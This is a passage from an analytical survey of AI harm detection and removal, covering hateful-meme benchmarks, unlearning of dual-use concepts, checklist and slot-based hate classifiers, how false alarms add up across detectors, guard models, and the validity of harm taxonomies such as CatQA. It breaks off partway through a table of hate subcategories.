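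Their dataset of 10,000 memes is built on such swaps. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a replacement picture or text that would make it harmless. A classifier that reads only the text must give the same answer for a hateful meme and for a harmless version with a different picture, so it gets one of them wrong. The team also removed memes that contained slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture shows. A list of forbidden words or pictures would miss most of the hateful memes that remained.

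On the original test set, half of which was hateful, a text-only model reached 62.8% accuracy, an image-only model reached 52.7%, and the best model that used both text and images reached 69.5%. People reached 84.7%.

Specially trained models have since closed most of the gap. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that training raised an open seven-billion-parameter model from 63.4% to 83.5%, although the 83.5% and the human figure may come from different test sets. They first taught the model background knowledge about the memes, then trained it to classify them, then trained it again on the memes it was least sure about.

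General-purpose models do less well without such training. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.7 on the benchmark. The score is macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and gives hateful and harmless memes equal weight. The benchmark is difficult partly because real memes refer to events and television programmes the model has to know about. GPT-5.5 scored 81.1 on the team's own set, MuPHI, where the picture and the text contain everything needed.

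Saha, Suresh and colleagues also checked how often models correctly judged both a hateful meme and its harmless counterpart. The highest rates they report are 25% on Hateful Memes and 35% on MuPHI. Open models usually described the picture and the text accurately but often failed to explain why the two were harmful together. Training on one dataset improved scores on that dataset but transferred poorly to others. One method, trained on memes about COVID-19, scored 80.8 on that subject and 47.3 on Hateful Memes.

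Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. *VModA* (2025) describes a manual check of 489 memes from the dataset, in which the checkers rejected 356 of the original labels. The share rejected estimates the error rate for the whole dataset only if the 489 were a random sample, but it fits the earlier point that careful people disagree about what counts as hate.

Hateful Memes measures detection, but harm that comes from a combination is a bigger problem for removal. An image generator that draws skunks and a language model that writes compliments contain nothing harmful to remove, and a user can combine their outputs afterwards. A single model that receives both parts has a better chance of recognizing the harm. Safety tests for vision-language models now include such cases, and *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses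 two benchmarks in which a safe picture and a safe question can lead to an unsafe answer.

### One concept with two uses

Someone who understands how networks fail can protect them or break into them, so a developer who removes the dual-use concept "cybersecurity" loses both uses.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a benchmark to test whether unlearning can remove one use and keep the other. They started from a public collection of harmful prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, an older model, and grouped them in four steps:

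1. GPT-5 gave each prompt a label of one or two words for the general ability behind it, and skipped prompts whose subject was harmful in itself. This produced 6,732 tagged examples.
2. Two graduate students checked about 15% of the labels. Their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
3. The students looked for narrow labels that belonged under a broader one, such as "SQL injection" and "database exploitation". Labels could share a group if they involved the same ability and harmful intent and could have similar harmless counterparts.
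4. They kept a group only if both had marked more than 90% of the same examples for it. They dropped groups of one or two examples, along with cases they could not agree on.

That left 2,583 harmful examples under 68 concepts. The largest concepts are cybersecurity with 302 examples, social engineering with 219 and disinformation with 103. GPT-5 then wrote a matching harmless question and answer for each harmful example. For instance, a request to steal users' data is paired with a question about protecting it.

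The grouping discarded 4,149 of the tagged examples, or 62%. Some of these might still fit one of the 68 concepts, but requiring a tidy list that both people agree on can apparently leave out many examples.

### Measuring the separation

Kale and Harris first trained each model on all the harmful and harmless answers, then used an unlearning method to remove the harmful ones. Another model, GPT-5.4, rated the results from 0 to 1. For each concept,

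separation = average helpfulness on harmless questions − average harmfulness on harmful questions

The overall score weights each concept by its number of questions. Llama-3.1-8B after RMU scored 0.52 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmfulness, so its separation was 0.31. A perfect model would score 1. A score near zero can mean that the model helps everyone or that it helps nobody.

They tested RMU, gradient ascent, SimNPO and UNDIAL on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their version of gradient ascent also trains the model normally on the harmless answers. SimNPO penalises the model for assigning high probability to the harmful answers, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions, adjusted to make the harmful words less probable.

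| Model or method | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both uses | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Trained on harmless use only | 0.56 | not tested | not tested | 0.62 |
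| Trained to refuse harmful use | 0.34 | not tested | not tested | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent scored near zero on the Qwen models because it ruined the helpful use along with the harmful one. On the smallest model, helpfulness fell to 0.08 and harmfulness to 0.07.

Kale and Harris conclude that current methods fail to improve separation. The results in their table are slightly better than that, since SimNPO and RMU outperform the original model in all four columns. However, the gain comes entirely from helpfulness, which the first round of training had raised by teaching the models good answers to the harmless questions. Harmfulness after SimNPO or RMU was at least double the original model's in every case. The original models' helpfulness, between 0.26 and 0.44, also looks low for models that people use to answer ordinary questions, and a higher figure would have shrunk or reversed the gain.

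The model trained only on the harmless answers is the fairer standard because it shows the result of this round of training without the harmful answers. RMU achieved about half as much separation as that model. Plain refusal training also beat every unlearning method, but it left the harmful answers out of training, so it had nothing to remove.

### Which concepts separate well

The separation varies widely between concepts, and their ranking depends on the model. In Qwen-2.5-3B, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts for all four methods, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best three for all four methods were encryption, social engineering and telecommunications. Automation was in the top three for three of the methods on Qwen, but in the bottom three for all four on Llama.

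A concept that one model separates well may be hard to separate in another, so a developer would have to test the list of concepts again for every model. Changing the method mostly improves or worsens separation for all the concepts together.

Two features of the data may make the methods look better than they are. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a method could learn to suppress an older model's way of writing. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in probes for harmful prompts. GPT-5 also wrote the test questions from the training answers, so the scores partly measure memory of those answers. On the other hand, the benchmark leaves out subjects such as bioterrorism, where the harm is more serious and a developer might accept losing more harmless uses.

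### Protecting the harmless use first

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, responds to this problem by restricting where an edit can act. The method runs harmless questions from ConceptGuard through the model and records the hidden activations h that enter a weight matrix W. It finds the few directions that hold 95% of their energy, places them in a matrix V, and forms

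P = I − VVᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. As in ablation by projection, multiplying an activation by P deletes its part along the harmless directions. The developer changes W to W + ΔW·P, so the change ΔW affects only what P leaves over.

Suppose that harmless questions produce activations along (1, 0). P removes this direction, so it maps the harmless activation (5, 0) to (0, 0), and the edit does nothing. It maps a harmful question's activation of (5, 2) to (0, 2), on which the edit can act. If harmful and harmless questions produced the same activations, P would leave nothing in either case, and the edit would change neither. Ronchetti edits the last quarter of the layers, reasoning that by then the model has processed the whole sentence and the activations for harmful and harmless uses have diverged. In the edited matrices, the harmless directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions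 on average.

One version of the method trains a small adapter by gradient ascent on 800 passages about hacking. Another computes the edit directly, without training, and was generally less effective at making models refuse. The table gives results for the trained version on 519 pairs of ConceptGuard questions that Ronchetti held back, and on two multiple-choice tests. Each cell shows the figure before and after the edit.

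| Model | Harmful requests answered, % | WMDP cybersecurity, % correct | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the harmless questions. Ronchetti also uses the term "separation", defining it as the share of harmless questions answered minus the share of harmful requests answered. Qwen's separation reached 0.96, but this measure counts refusals rather than rating answers, so it can't be compared with Kale and Harris's scores.

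The edit worked well at making Qwen refuse but poorly at removal, because the model kept nearly all its hacking knowledge. Ronchetti acknowledges this and suggests that the edit strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. SmolLM3 fits that explanation, since it hardly ever refused before or after the edit. Granite was the only model to lose much hacking knowledge, and its general knowledge score also fell by 20 points.

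Granite's results also show that the measure of harmless use is too lenient, because it counts wrong answers as well as right ones. Granite still answered 99.8% of the harmless questions after that loss.

It's not clear that the projection is what preserved the model's ability to answer harmless questions, because a second Qwen adapter that Ronchetti trained without it showed no loss either. In the same test, the unprojected version answered 4.2% of harmful requests and the projected version 1.5%. But when a harmless question and answer came before the harmful request, the projected version answered 15.8% and the unprojected one answered none. The projected version did hold up better when Ronchetti trained both again on hacking text, but its hacking score had dropped by only about one point to begin with, so there was little to recover. Ronchetti reports no comparison with RMU or SimNPO.

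The forget data concerned only hacking, while the test questions covered all of ConceptGuard's concepts. Cybersecurity accounts for about 12% of the pairs, but the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered fell by almost 19 percentage points, so refusals must have increased for other concepts too. This wider effect is useful to a developer who cannot list every harm. It also suggests that the edit strengthened the model's existing general tendency to refuse and did not train it to distinguish the two uses of each concept.

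## Classifiers built from narrow questions

A classifier can look for hate with one broad question or several narrow ones. Splitting is simpler here than in removal, because the developer doesn't have to merge the answers into one set of weights, and a wrong answer doesn't damage the model that the classifier protects. But splitting doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In the most direct comparison, *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), several questions lowered accuracy more often than they raised it. The clearer benefits are that the developer can see why the classifier flagged a text and can extend the classifier with little work.

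### Conditions and kinds

To detect hate, a developer can split it into conditions or into kinds. A classifier joins conditions with AND because a text must meet all of them. The text has to attack someone, and the attack has to concern a protected characteristic such as religion. Kinds include threats, slurs and dehumanising comparisons, and the classifier joins them with OR because any one is enough. The components in the removal experiments are kinds, since each is harmful by itself.

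Combining questions with AND makes a classifier miss more hate, while combining them with OR makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose each question gets a correct "yes" for 90% of hateful texts, and the errors are independent. With AND, a classifier that requires two "yes" answers finds 81% of the hate, and one that requires three finds 73%. It also raises fewer false alarms, because one correct "no" is enough to clear a harmless text. With OR, any single "yes" produces a verdict of hate, so the classifier catches more hateful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

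### Ten ratings on one scale

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) replaced the yes-or-no label with a score, rather than using either rule. The score runs from supportive speech, through insults and dehumanisation, to calls for genocide. Over 11,000 people recruited online rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit by answering ten questions about each comment, on topics such as respect, insult, humiliation, dehumanisation and violence.

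A Rasch model, a type of statistical model with roots in educational testing, combines the answers. For comment n, question i and rater j, it compares the probabilities of two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree":

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Here θₙ is the hate score of comment n, δᵢ is how hateful a comment has to be before raters give high answers to question i, αⱼ is rater j's threshold, and τₖ is the extra step from answer k − 1 to answer k.

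Suppose a comment has θ = 1, a rater has α = 0, and τ is 0. If the insult question has δ = −1, the right-hand side is 2, so the rater is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the more hateful of the two answers. If the genocide question has δ = 3, the right-hand side is −2, so the less hateful answer is about 7.4 times as likely. A rater with α = 1 is slower to see hate, and the ratio on the insult question drops to about 2.7.

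A fitting procedure estimates all these values together. To make the raters comparable, Kennedy and colleagues gave each one 6 comments from a shared reference set and 20 others. Two raters can then disagree about a comment without either being wrong, if each is consistent. The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. The method measures part of the disagreement over what counts as hate, but someone still has to choose the score at which hate begins.

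Splitting made little difference when Kennedy and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a language model often used for classification, to predict the scores. Predicting the components and combining them gave a correlation of 0.843 with the raters' scores, and predicting the score directly gave 0.839. Both versions predicted a score built from components, so the comparison can't show whether that score captures hate better than a single label would. However, the component version shows which ratings led to a high score.

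Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) point out in *Rating the Raters* that one of the ten questions also asks whether the comment is hate speech, so the broad question was not fully removed. They gave the same questions to nine recent language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All nine gave hateful ratings more readily than the median human rater. Relative to this general tendency, they were especially quick to say yes to the broad hate-speech question, but usually more reluctant to say yes to the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Based on the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models take the severe questions more literally than people do and apply the broad label more widely. If so, a classifier that flags a comment when a model says yes to any of the severe questions could miss comments that the broad question would catch.

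The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol started with genocide and ended with sentiment, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers.

### A moderation policy as slots

*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) divides a hate-speech policy into rules, such as those against threats and dehumanisation, and divides each rule into slots. "Immigrants are parasites" fills all three slots of the dehumanisation rule: a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison. "Artists are parasites" leaves the protected characteristic slot empty, because the policy does not protect occupations. A post breaks the policy if it fills every slot (AND) of at least one rule (OR), unless a further slot shows that the writer rejects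 the hateful view.

Annotators marked the slots in 3,535 posts, and the researchers trained a model to find them. The verdict follows automatically from the filled slots, so the slots are the actual grounds for the decision, not an explanation added later. Harmless posts also help train the model, since "Artists are parasites" still contains a dehumanising comparison.

The slot model detected hateful posts less accurately than an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. Its F1 score was 74.8, while the RoBERTa classifier scored between 79.0 and 80.7 over five training runs. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. However, the RoBERTa classifier was much less stable on positive sentences about social groups. Its accuracy on them ranged from 23% to 76% across the five runs, which differed only in their random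 starting point.

The slot model wasn't clearly more robust than RoBERTa. It scored 45.8 on a test with deliberately altered posts, while the five RoBERTa runs averaged 49.2. It reproduced all of the annotators' slots and their wording for only 14% of posts, though Calabrese and colleagues found that people matched one another on only 22% of harmless posts. In a post about keeping foxes out, the model filled the target slot with "apes", a word that wasn't in the post. An error like this is at least easy to locate, unlike one in a classifier that returns only a verdict.

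### One question or several

Newer work asks general language models the narrow questions. In *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur or only quotes someone else. A small decision tree learns from labelled examples how to combine the answers.

This method beat a single direct question in 37 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the HateXplain dataset, for instance, the AUC rose from 0.625 to 0.802. (AUC is the probability that a hateful text gets a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But the method also had help that the direct question lacked, since each narrow question came with an explanation and worked examples, and the tree had learned from labelled data.

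The checklist was no more accurate than training the whole language model on labelled hate speech when tested on the dataset used for training. Girón and colleagues also tested both approaches on other datasets, where the checklist had the higher average in only 8 of 24 combinations of model and training data. These included five of the eight combinations trained on HateXplain, but none trained on the large dataset from Kennedy and colleagues. Narrow questions may therefore help most when the available labels transfer poorly to other texts.

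Paschalides and colleagues compared the direct and split versions more fairly by giving both the same texts and definition of hate. In the split version, the model usually answered whether a text targeted people for their identity and whether it was abusive, and the text was labeled "hate" only if both answers were yes. One dataset had a more complicated rule that also covered intent and support for hateful groups. The table gives macro-F1 scores for six of the ten models, with the direct score before the split score in each cell. MHS is the data from Kennedy and colleagues, Dynamic contains texts written to fool classifiers, and HateCheck contains constructed test cases.

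| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 82.6 → 84.3 | 69.1 → 68.2 | 73.8 → 72.9 | 96.0 → 95.7 |
| Laya | 65.5 → 53.4 | 69.5 → 73.2 | 73.3 → 77.5 | 70.1 → 69.0 |
| Decider | 58.6 → 55.2 | 80.1 → 70.7 | 67.7 → 70.6 | 73.0 → 39.0 |
| SemIf with Qwen3.5-2B | 47.9 → 53.4 | 22.0 → 57.8 | 41.6 → 45.6 | 48.3 → 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8 → 85.1 | 69.1 → 62.7 | 67.7 → 62.2 | 97.4 → 95.0 |
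| GPT-6 Sol | 89.7 → 89.5 | 68.2 → 68.3 | 77.6 → 72.0 | 97.6 → 97.8 |

On the first three datasets, splitting significantly raised the score in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, it lowered the score for three of the ten models and raised it for none. Neither commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, improved significantly on any dataset.

Many of the changes are what one would expect when a text counts as hateful only if both answers are "yes". Decider's recall on HateCheck fell from 76% to 17% because a wrong "no" to either question was enough to clear a hateful text. A small Qwen model that had labelled almost every MHS comment hateful improved the most. Splitting the category removed 1,255 of its false alarms, nearly always because the model detected abuse but no attack on anyone's identity.

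The commercial models, by contrast, found more of the hate in the first three datasets after splitting, but also raised more false alarms. Under an AND rule, this means they often answered yes to both narrow questions about a text they had not called hateful when asked directly, so narrow questions aren't necessarily stricter.

The six decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers, were much better at identifying the group mentioned in a text than at naming the type of hateful conduct, such as a threat or dehumanisation. Their macro-F1 scores were all above 92 for the group and no higher than 54 for the type of conduct, although some of those types were rare in the data. This difference favours splitting by target group, as SPUNGE did, over splitting by conduct.

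### How false alarms add up

Detectors for different kinds of harm work as a union, meaning that the system flags a text if any of them does. If n independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate f, the union's rate is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Ten detectors at 1% each give 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Fifty-five give 42.5%.

The false-alarm rate matters most when harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful and the system catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 99 harmless messages, so nearly half of the messages it flags are harmful. With a rate of 9.6%, it flags about 950 harmless messages, so fewer than one in eleven of the messages it flags are harmful.

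To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, each of ten independent detectors must have a rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%. A detector usually gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but also lets more harmful texts through. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful texts both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful texts score 3 points higher on average. A threshold with 1% false alarms then catches 75% of the harmful texts, and one with 0.1% catches only 46%. With 55 detectors, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.018% and would catch 29%.

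The total depends on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap. It is 1% if all ten raise false alarms on exactly the same texts and 10% if no two ever do, so the 9.6% for independent detectors is close to the worst case. Real detectors probably fall in between, because a harmless news report about a massacre could trigger the detectors for violence, hate and weapons together. If half of each detector's false alarms come from texts that trigger all ten and the other half are independent, the total is about 5.4%.

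However, detectors that make the same false alarms may well miss the same harmful texts. An extreme case is taking the highest score from 55 nearly identical probes, as in the experiment on Llama's harm directions. False alarms would add up much more slowly than the formula predicts, but the extra probes would catch little that a single one missed.

The developer can measure the actual total by running the whole set on harmless text, without guessing the correlation, and can then set a different threshold for each component. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification*, published in 2026, describes a small classifier of this type. It scores a text for seven categories and labels it safe only if no score passes its threshold. The developer can adjust each threshold without retraining. The seven categories combine 12 standard hazards so that each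 has enough training examples, a requirement that also limits how finely one can split.

### An umbrella label for harm

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of IBM safety classifiers with both broad and narrow labels. The developer inserts a definition into the prompt, and the classifier answers yes or no. The definition can cover harm in general or a specific risk, such as violence, sexual content, social bias or unethical behaviour.

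The umbrella label covers more than the six specific categories combined. Annotators marked a text as unsafe if it fitted any of the six or was otherwise "unsafe by common-sense". Harmful text outside the six categories could therefore still be labelled unsafe in the training data, which combining the six narrow labels would not allow.

On a collection of public safety tests, Padhi and colleagues compared the umbrella label with classifiers from Meta (Llama Guard) and Google (ShieldGemma):

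| Classifier | Target | Recall, % | Precision, % | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 8B | Harm in general | 73.5 | 78.1 | 75.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | Any category on its standard list | 62.7 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Any category on its standard list | 60.7 | 85.7 | 71.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | Dangerous content only | 29.5 | 84.9 | 43.8 |

Classifiers with broader targets found more harm, and the umbrella label had the lowest precision. But the classifiers also differ in their underlying models and training data. ShieldGemma was at a particular disadvantage because it used only one of its policies, while the tests counted every kind of harm.

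A cleaner test would use Granite Guardian alone. It would apply each specific definition to the same texts, flag a text if any answer is yes, and compare the result with the umbrella definition's result at the same false-alarm rate. Padhi and colleagues used only the umbrella definition in their main evaluation of harmful content, explaining that standards for the other risks were still developing. Even with this single definition, the model detected only 68% of harmful content at a false-alarm rate of about 10%, so keeping the false-alarm rate of the combined specific definitions at 1% would be hard.

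### Categories outside the list

An average score can hide categories that a classifier barely detects. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety classifiers on 27 risk categories based on the European Union's AI Act. Llama Guard 2 had an average F1 of 0.478, but its scores for individual categories ranged from 0.053 to 0.821.

*ProGuard* (2025) tests how models handle missing categories by deleting half the categories from a list of harms and asking whether a piece of unsafe content belongs to one of the remaining categories or to none. Most models did badly, though one trained for the task did considerably better. The task is harder than recognising that content is unsafe, but a model that can do it would help developers know when the list needs another category.

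Results on unfamiliar datasets give rougher evidence of missing categories. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small classifier on one collection of unsafe prompts. The largest version scored 87.5 on test prompts from that collection, but 79.0 and 70.0 on two other collections. Missing categories may explain some of the drop, but differences in style and labelling may also contribute.

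### Policies supplied as text

Some recent classifiers have no fixed categories. They take a written policy as input, so a developer can add a rule by writing it down. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.5% for one such classifier, which also names the clauses a text violates. It does most of its reasoning in ten internal tokens, which makes it about 11 times as fast as a comparable model that reasons in written sentences.

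A long policy brings back the problem of asking too many questions. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (2026) has 3,000 policies and 61,699 rules, about 21 per policy. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first chooses the relevant policy from a tree, then judges the content only by that policy. False alarms from unrelated rules then can't add up, but choosing the wrong branch can cause a miss. The system chose the right branch in 93.1% of cases and judged safety correctly in 93.7%.

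A classifier can be accurate without applying the policy, because its general concept of harm may happen to give the same verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests for this by keeping an image the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict reverses. A classifier that ignores the policy must get one of the two cases wrong. The benchmark also includes policy definitions that were absent from training.

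Paschalides and colleagues compared how well models agreed with human hate speech labels with and without a definition. In 28 comparisons, the definition significantly raised agreement 8 times and lowered it 8 times. On the Dynamic dataset, it changed one model's verdict on 21% of the texts. Judged by the labels, 7% went from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong. Even CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given a definition. Some of these apparent errors may be correct applications of the definition, since the annotators may not have followed the documented definition themselves. For HateXplain, Paschalides and colleagues had to take a definition from earlier research.

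### Repairing a miss

When a detector misses a component, the developer can add a question, a rule or another detector without changing the guarded model. Fixing a removal that missed a component means changing the model's weights again, merging the new change with the old ones and rechecking the model's other abilities. Islam and Surdeanu argue for an external guardrail partly because retraining a language model for every new safety concern is expensive.

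In Girón and colleagues' experiment, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model took 13.5 hours to answer the checklist's ten questions about each of 39,568 comments. Training the decision tree took almost no time. Fine-tuning the model on the same comments took nearly 30 hours. Adding an eleventh question would mean getting one more answer per comment, which would take roughly 80 minutes at the same speed, and training a new tree.

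The developer can also easily undo a bad addition by raising the new detector's threshold or switching it off. But each added detector brings more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, going from ten detectors to eleven raises the share of harmless inputs flagged from 9.6% to 10.5%, even when nobody sends the new kind of harm. Adding a detector also comes too late to stop anything the system has already let through.

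## Drawing up the list of components

A developer can check a list of components for gaps before relying on it. Social scientists can't observe democracy or intelligence directly, so they measure each through a list of things they can observe, and they have ways to check whether the list matches the idea. The same checks work on harm categories. In CatQA, the list behind the 55 harm directions in Llama, they reveal duplicates, harmless entries and missing harms.

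### From a word to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. For hate, the levels might look like this:

1. The background concept is everything that people mean by "hate".
2. The systematized concept is the definition that a particular team adopts, such as "text that demeans people because of a protected characteristic".
3. The indicators are the signs that the team looks for and the rules for scoring them. The signs could be slurs, threats and comparisons with animals.
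4. The scores are the results for individual texts.

The components of a harm category are indicators. Testing them cannot settle whether a bitter joke counts as hate, because that is a dispute about the definition. Once a definition is agreed, a developer can check against cases whether the components include every kind of text that fits it. Adcock and Collier therefore advise taking the definition as given while checking the indicators, because otherwise a discussion of what is missing turns into an argument about what the word means.

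In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to text that demeans social groups. In their example, a team first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then searches the research on language and prejudice for patterns it can count, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. A colleague might notice that these patterns leave out common slurs. A disabled person might add calling disabled people "inspirational", which a team looking for insults would probably miss.

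According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often design a test for a concept without first defining it. Annotators then rely on their own definitions, which may conflict. For example, they may disagree on whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. A written definition is also easier for people without technical training to challenge than a classifier is.

A developer who doesn't define the harm category has nothing to compare the components with. The list of components then becomes the definition, so its coverage is 100% by construction.

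### Missing parts and wrong parts

Content validity is the degree to which the indicators capture the whole concept. Adcock and Collier check it by looking for important elements that the indicators omit and for elements that don't belong. Their examples come from research on democracy. Several scholars included universal suffrage in their definition but scored countries on male suffrage alone. When another researcher added women's suffrage, the scores changed substantially. A different measure used the share of votes won by all parties except the largest as a sign of political competition. Critics objected that this partly measures how a country's party system is organised.

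A single indicator can miss relevant cases and also include irrelevant ones. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests.

Omitting a component from a harm list adds to the remainder, and including one that doesn't belong causes side damage. Jacobs and Wallach also require a measure to combine its components correctly, which they call structural validity. A list that treats every component as harmful by itself fails this requirement for a picture of a child drinking wine, because only the combination of child and wine is harmful.

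Adcock and Collier warn that an indicator that includes every component may be slow and hard to use, and they suggest checking whether a proposed addition changes the scores much. Even when a list has good content validity, people can misapply it to particular cases.

### An audit of CatQA

Park and colleagues print the full list of CatQA's 55 subcategories:

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
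| Illegal activity | cybercrime; drugs; human trafficking; theft and robbery; weapons |
| Child abuse | emotional or psychological abuse; neglect; online predation; physical abuse; sexual exploitation content |
| Hate, harassment and violence | cyberbullying; gender-based violence; racial or ethnic hate; religious intolerance; terrorism and extremism |
| Malware and viruses | adware; malicious software; ransomware; spyware; trojans |
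| Physical harm | assault and battery; hazardous-material handling; self-harm; unsafe practices; weapon making |
| Economic harm | employment scams; financial fraud; intellectual-property theft; investment scams; market manipulation |
| Fraud and deception | counterfeiting; false advertising; identity theft; phishing; scamming |
| Adult content | adult-themed humour; erotic text; nude imagery; pornography; sexually explicit dialogue |
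| Political campaigning | election advertising; lobbying; partisan commentary; political activism; political misinformation |
| Privacy violation | data theft; deepfake creation; doxxing; surveillance; tracking and location monitoring |
| Tailored financial advice | debt management; personal investment advice; real-estate investment; retirement planning; tax planning |

Several entries overlap. "Weapons" is listed under illegal activity and "weapon making" under physical harm. "Malicious software" is the general term for the other four entries in its category, and "cybercrime" covers all five. A fake job offer that collects bank details could go under employment scams, financial fraud, scamming, phishing or identity theft. Overlap doesn't create gaps, but it makes the shares in the accounting formula ambiguous, because the formula assigns each case to a single component. A developer who unlearned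 every entry separately would also train on much of the same material several times.

At least ten of the 55 entries (18%) are ordinary lawful activities. They are the five kinds of financial advice, four of the five entries on politics (all except misinformation) and adult-themed humour. To write harmful prompts for these categories, Park and colleagues had to add the harm. Their harmful example of financial advice is a plan to put someone's entire savings into one meme stock, while the harmless example explains diversification. For politics, they contrast a campaign advertisement that impersonates a candidate with one that presents the candidate's positions accurately. The harm comes from the recklessness or the deception, neither of which is in the component names. A developer who took "retirement planning" or "partisan commentary" literally would remove help that many users want.

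Park and colleagues measured a weak category-specific harm signal for political campaigning and financial advice, but also for malware, economic harm and fraud, which clearly belong on the list. Their measurements therefore don't show which entries should be removed.

Other harms have no obvious entry. The hate category covers race, religion and gender, but not disability, and it covers sexual orientation only if a rater reads "gender-based violence" broadly. These gaps affect two of the five groups in the SPUNGE experiment, people with disabilities and LGBTQ people. Cruelty to animals, illegal logging and defamation are also missing. Murder isn't named, although most raters would probably put it under "assault and battery". "Unsafe practices" could cover much of what is left, such as dangerous medical advice, but an entry that vague is hard to turn into a forget set.

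The fixed number of entries may have caused some of these faults. The five entries for malware are a general term and four kinds of malware, while a single set of five covers hate, cyberbullying and terrorism.

### Splitting rules for a language model

A developer can also have a language model do the splitting. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, needed harmful requests to test a safety method, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draw up the list behind them. They started with hate, crime, violence, pornography and self-harm, and gave the model five rules for splitting each one:

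- High coverage: include the most common and most serious forms of the harm.
- Low overlap: separate the parts by the reasoning that makes them harmful, not by wording, events or the objects involved.
- Clear decisions: give each part an unambiguous rule for what belongs to it.
- Room for finer splits: choose parts that the model can divide again.
- Fewer parts where possible: merge parts that overlap instead of keeping them to fill a quota.

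The model also had to write criteria for including and excluding cases, then check its list for omissions and likely confusions. A second prompt with similar rules split each part again.

The rules conflict in several places. Shortening the list usually means merging or dropping rare forms of a harm. The coverage rule permits this because it mentions only the most common and most serious forms, so the rare ones end up in the remainder. Avoiding overlap can also open gaps. A threat against a religious minority is both hateful and violent, so a developer has to let it belong to two parts or write a rule that assigns it to one. If the developer excludes it from each part, expecting the other to include it, it belongs to neither. Clear decision rules work best on clear cases, so they tend to leave out disputed jokes and quotations.

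The preference for fewer parts also conflicted with the rest of the instructions, which set the number at three. All 20 splits produced three parts, giving 45 scenarios in total, although it is very unlikely that every kind of harm divides naturally into three.

The list for hate has these entries:

| Subcategory | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Race and ethnicity | Black; Asian; Hispanic |
| Gender and profession | cognition; appearance; interest |
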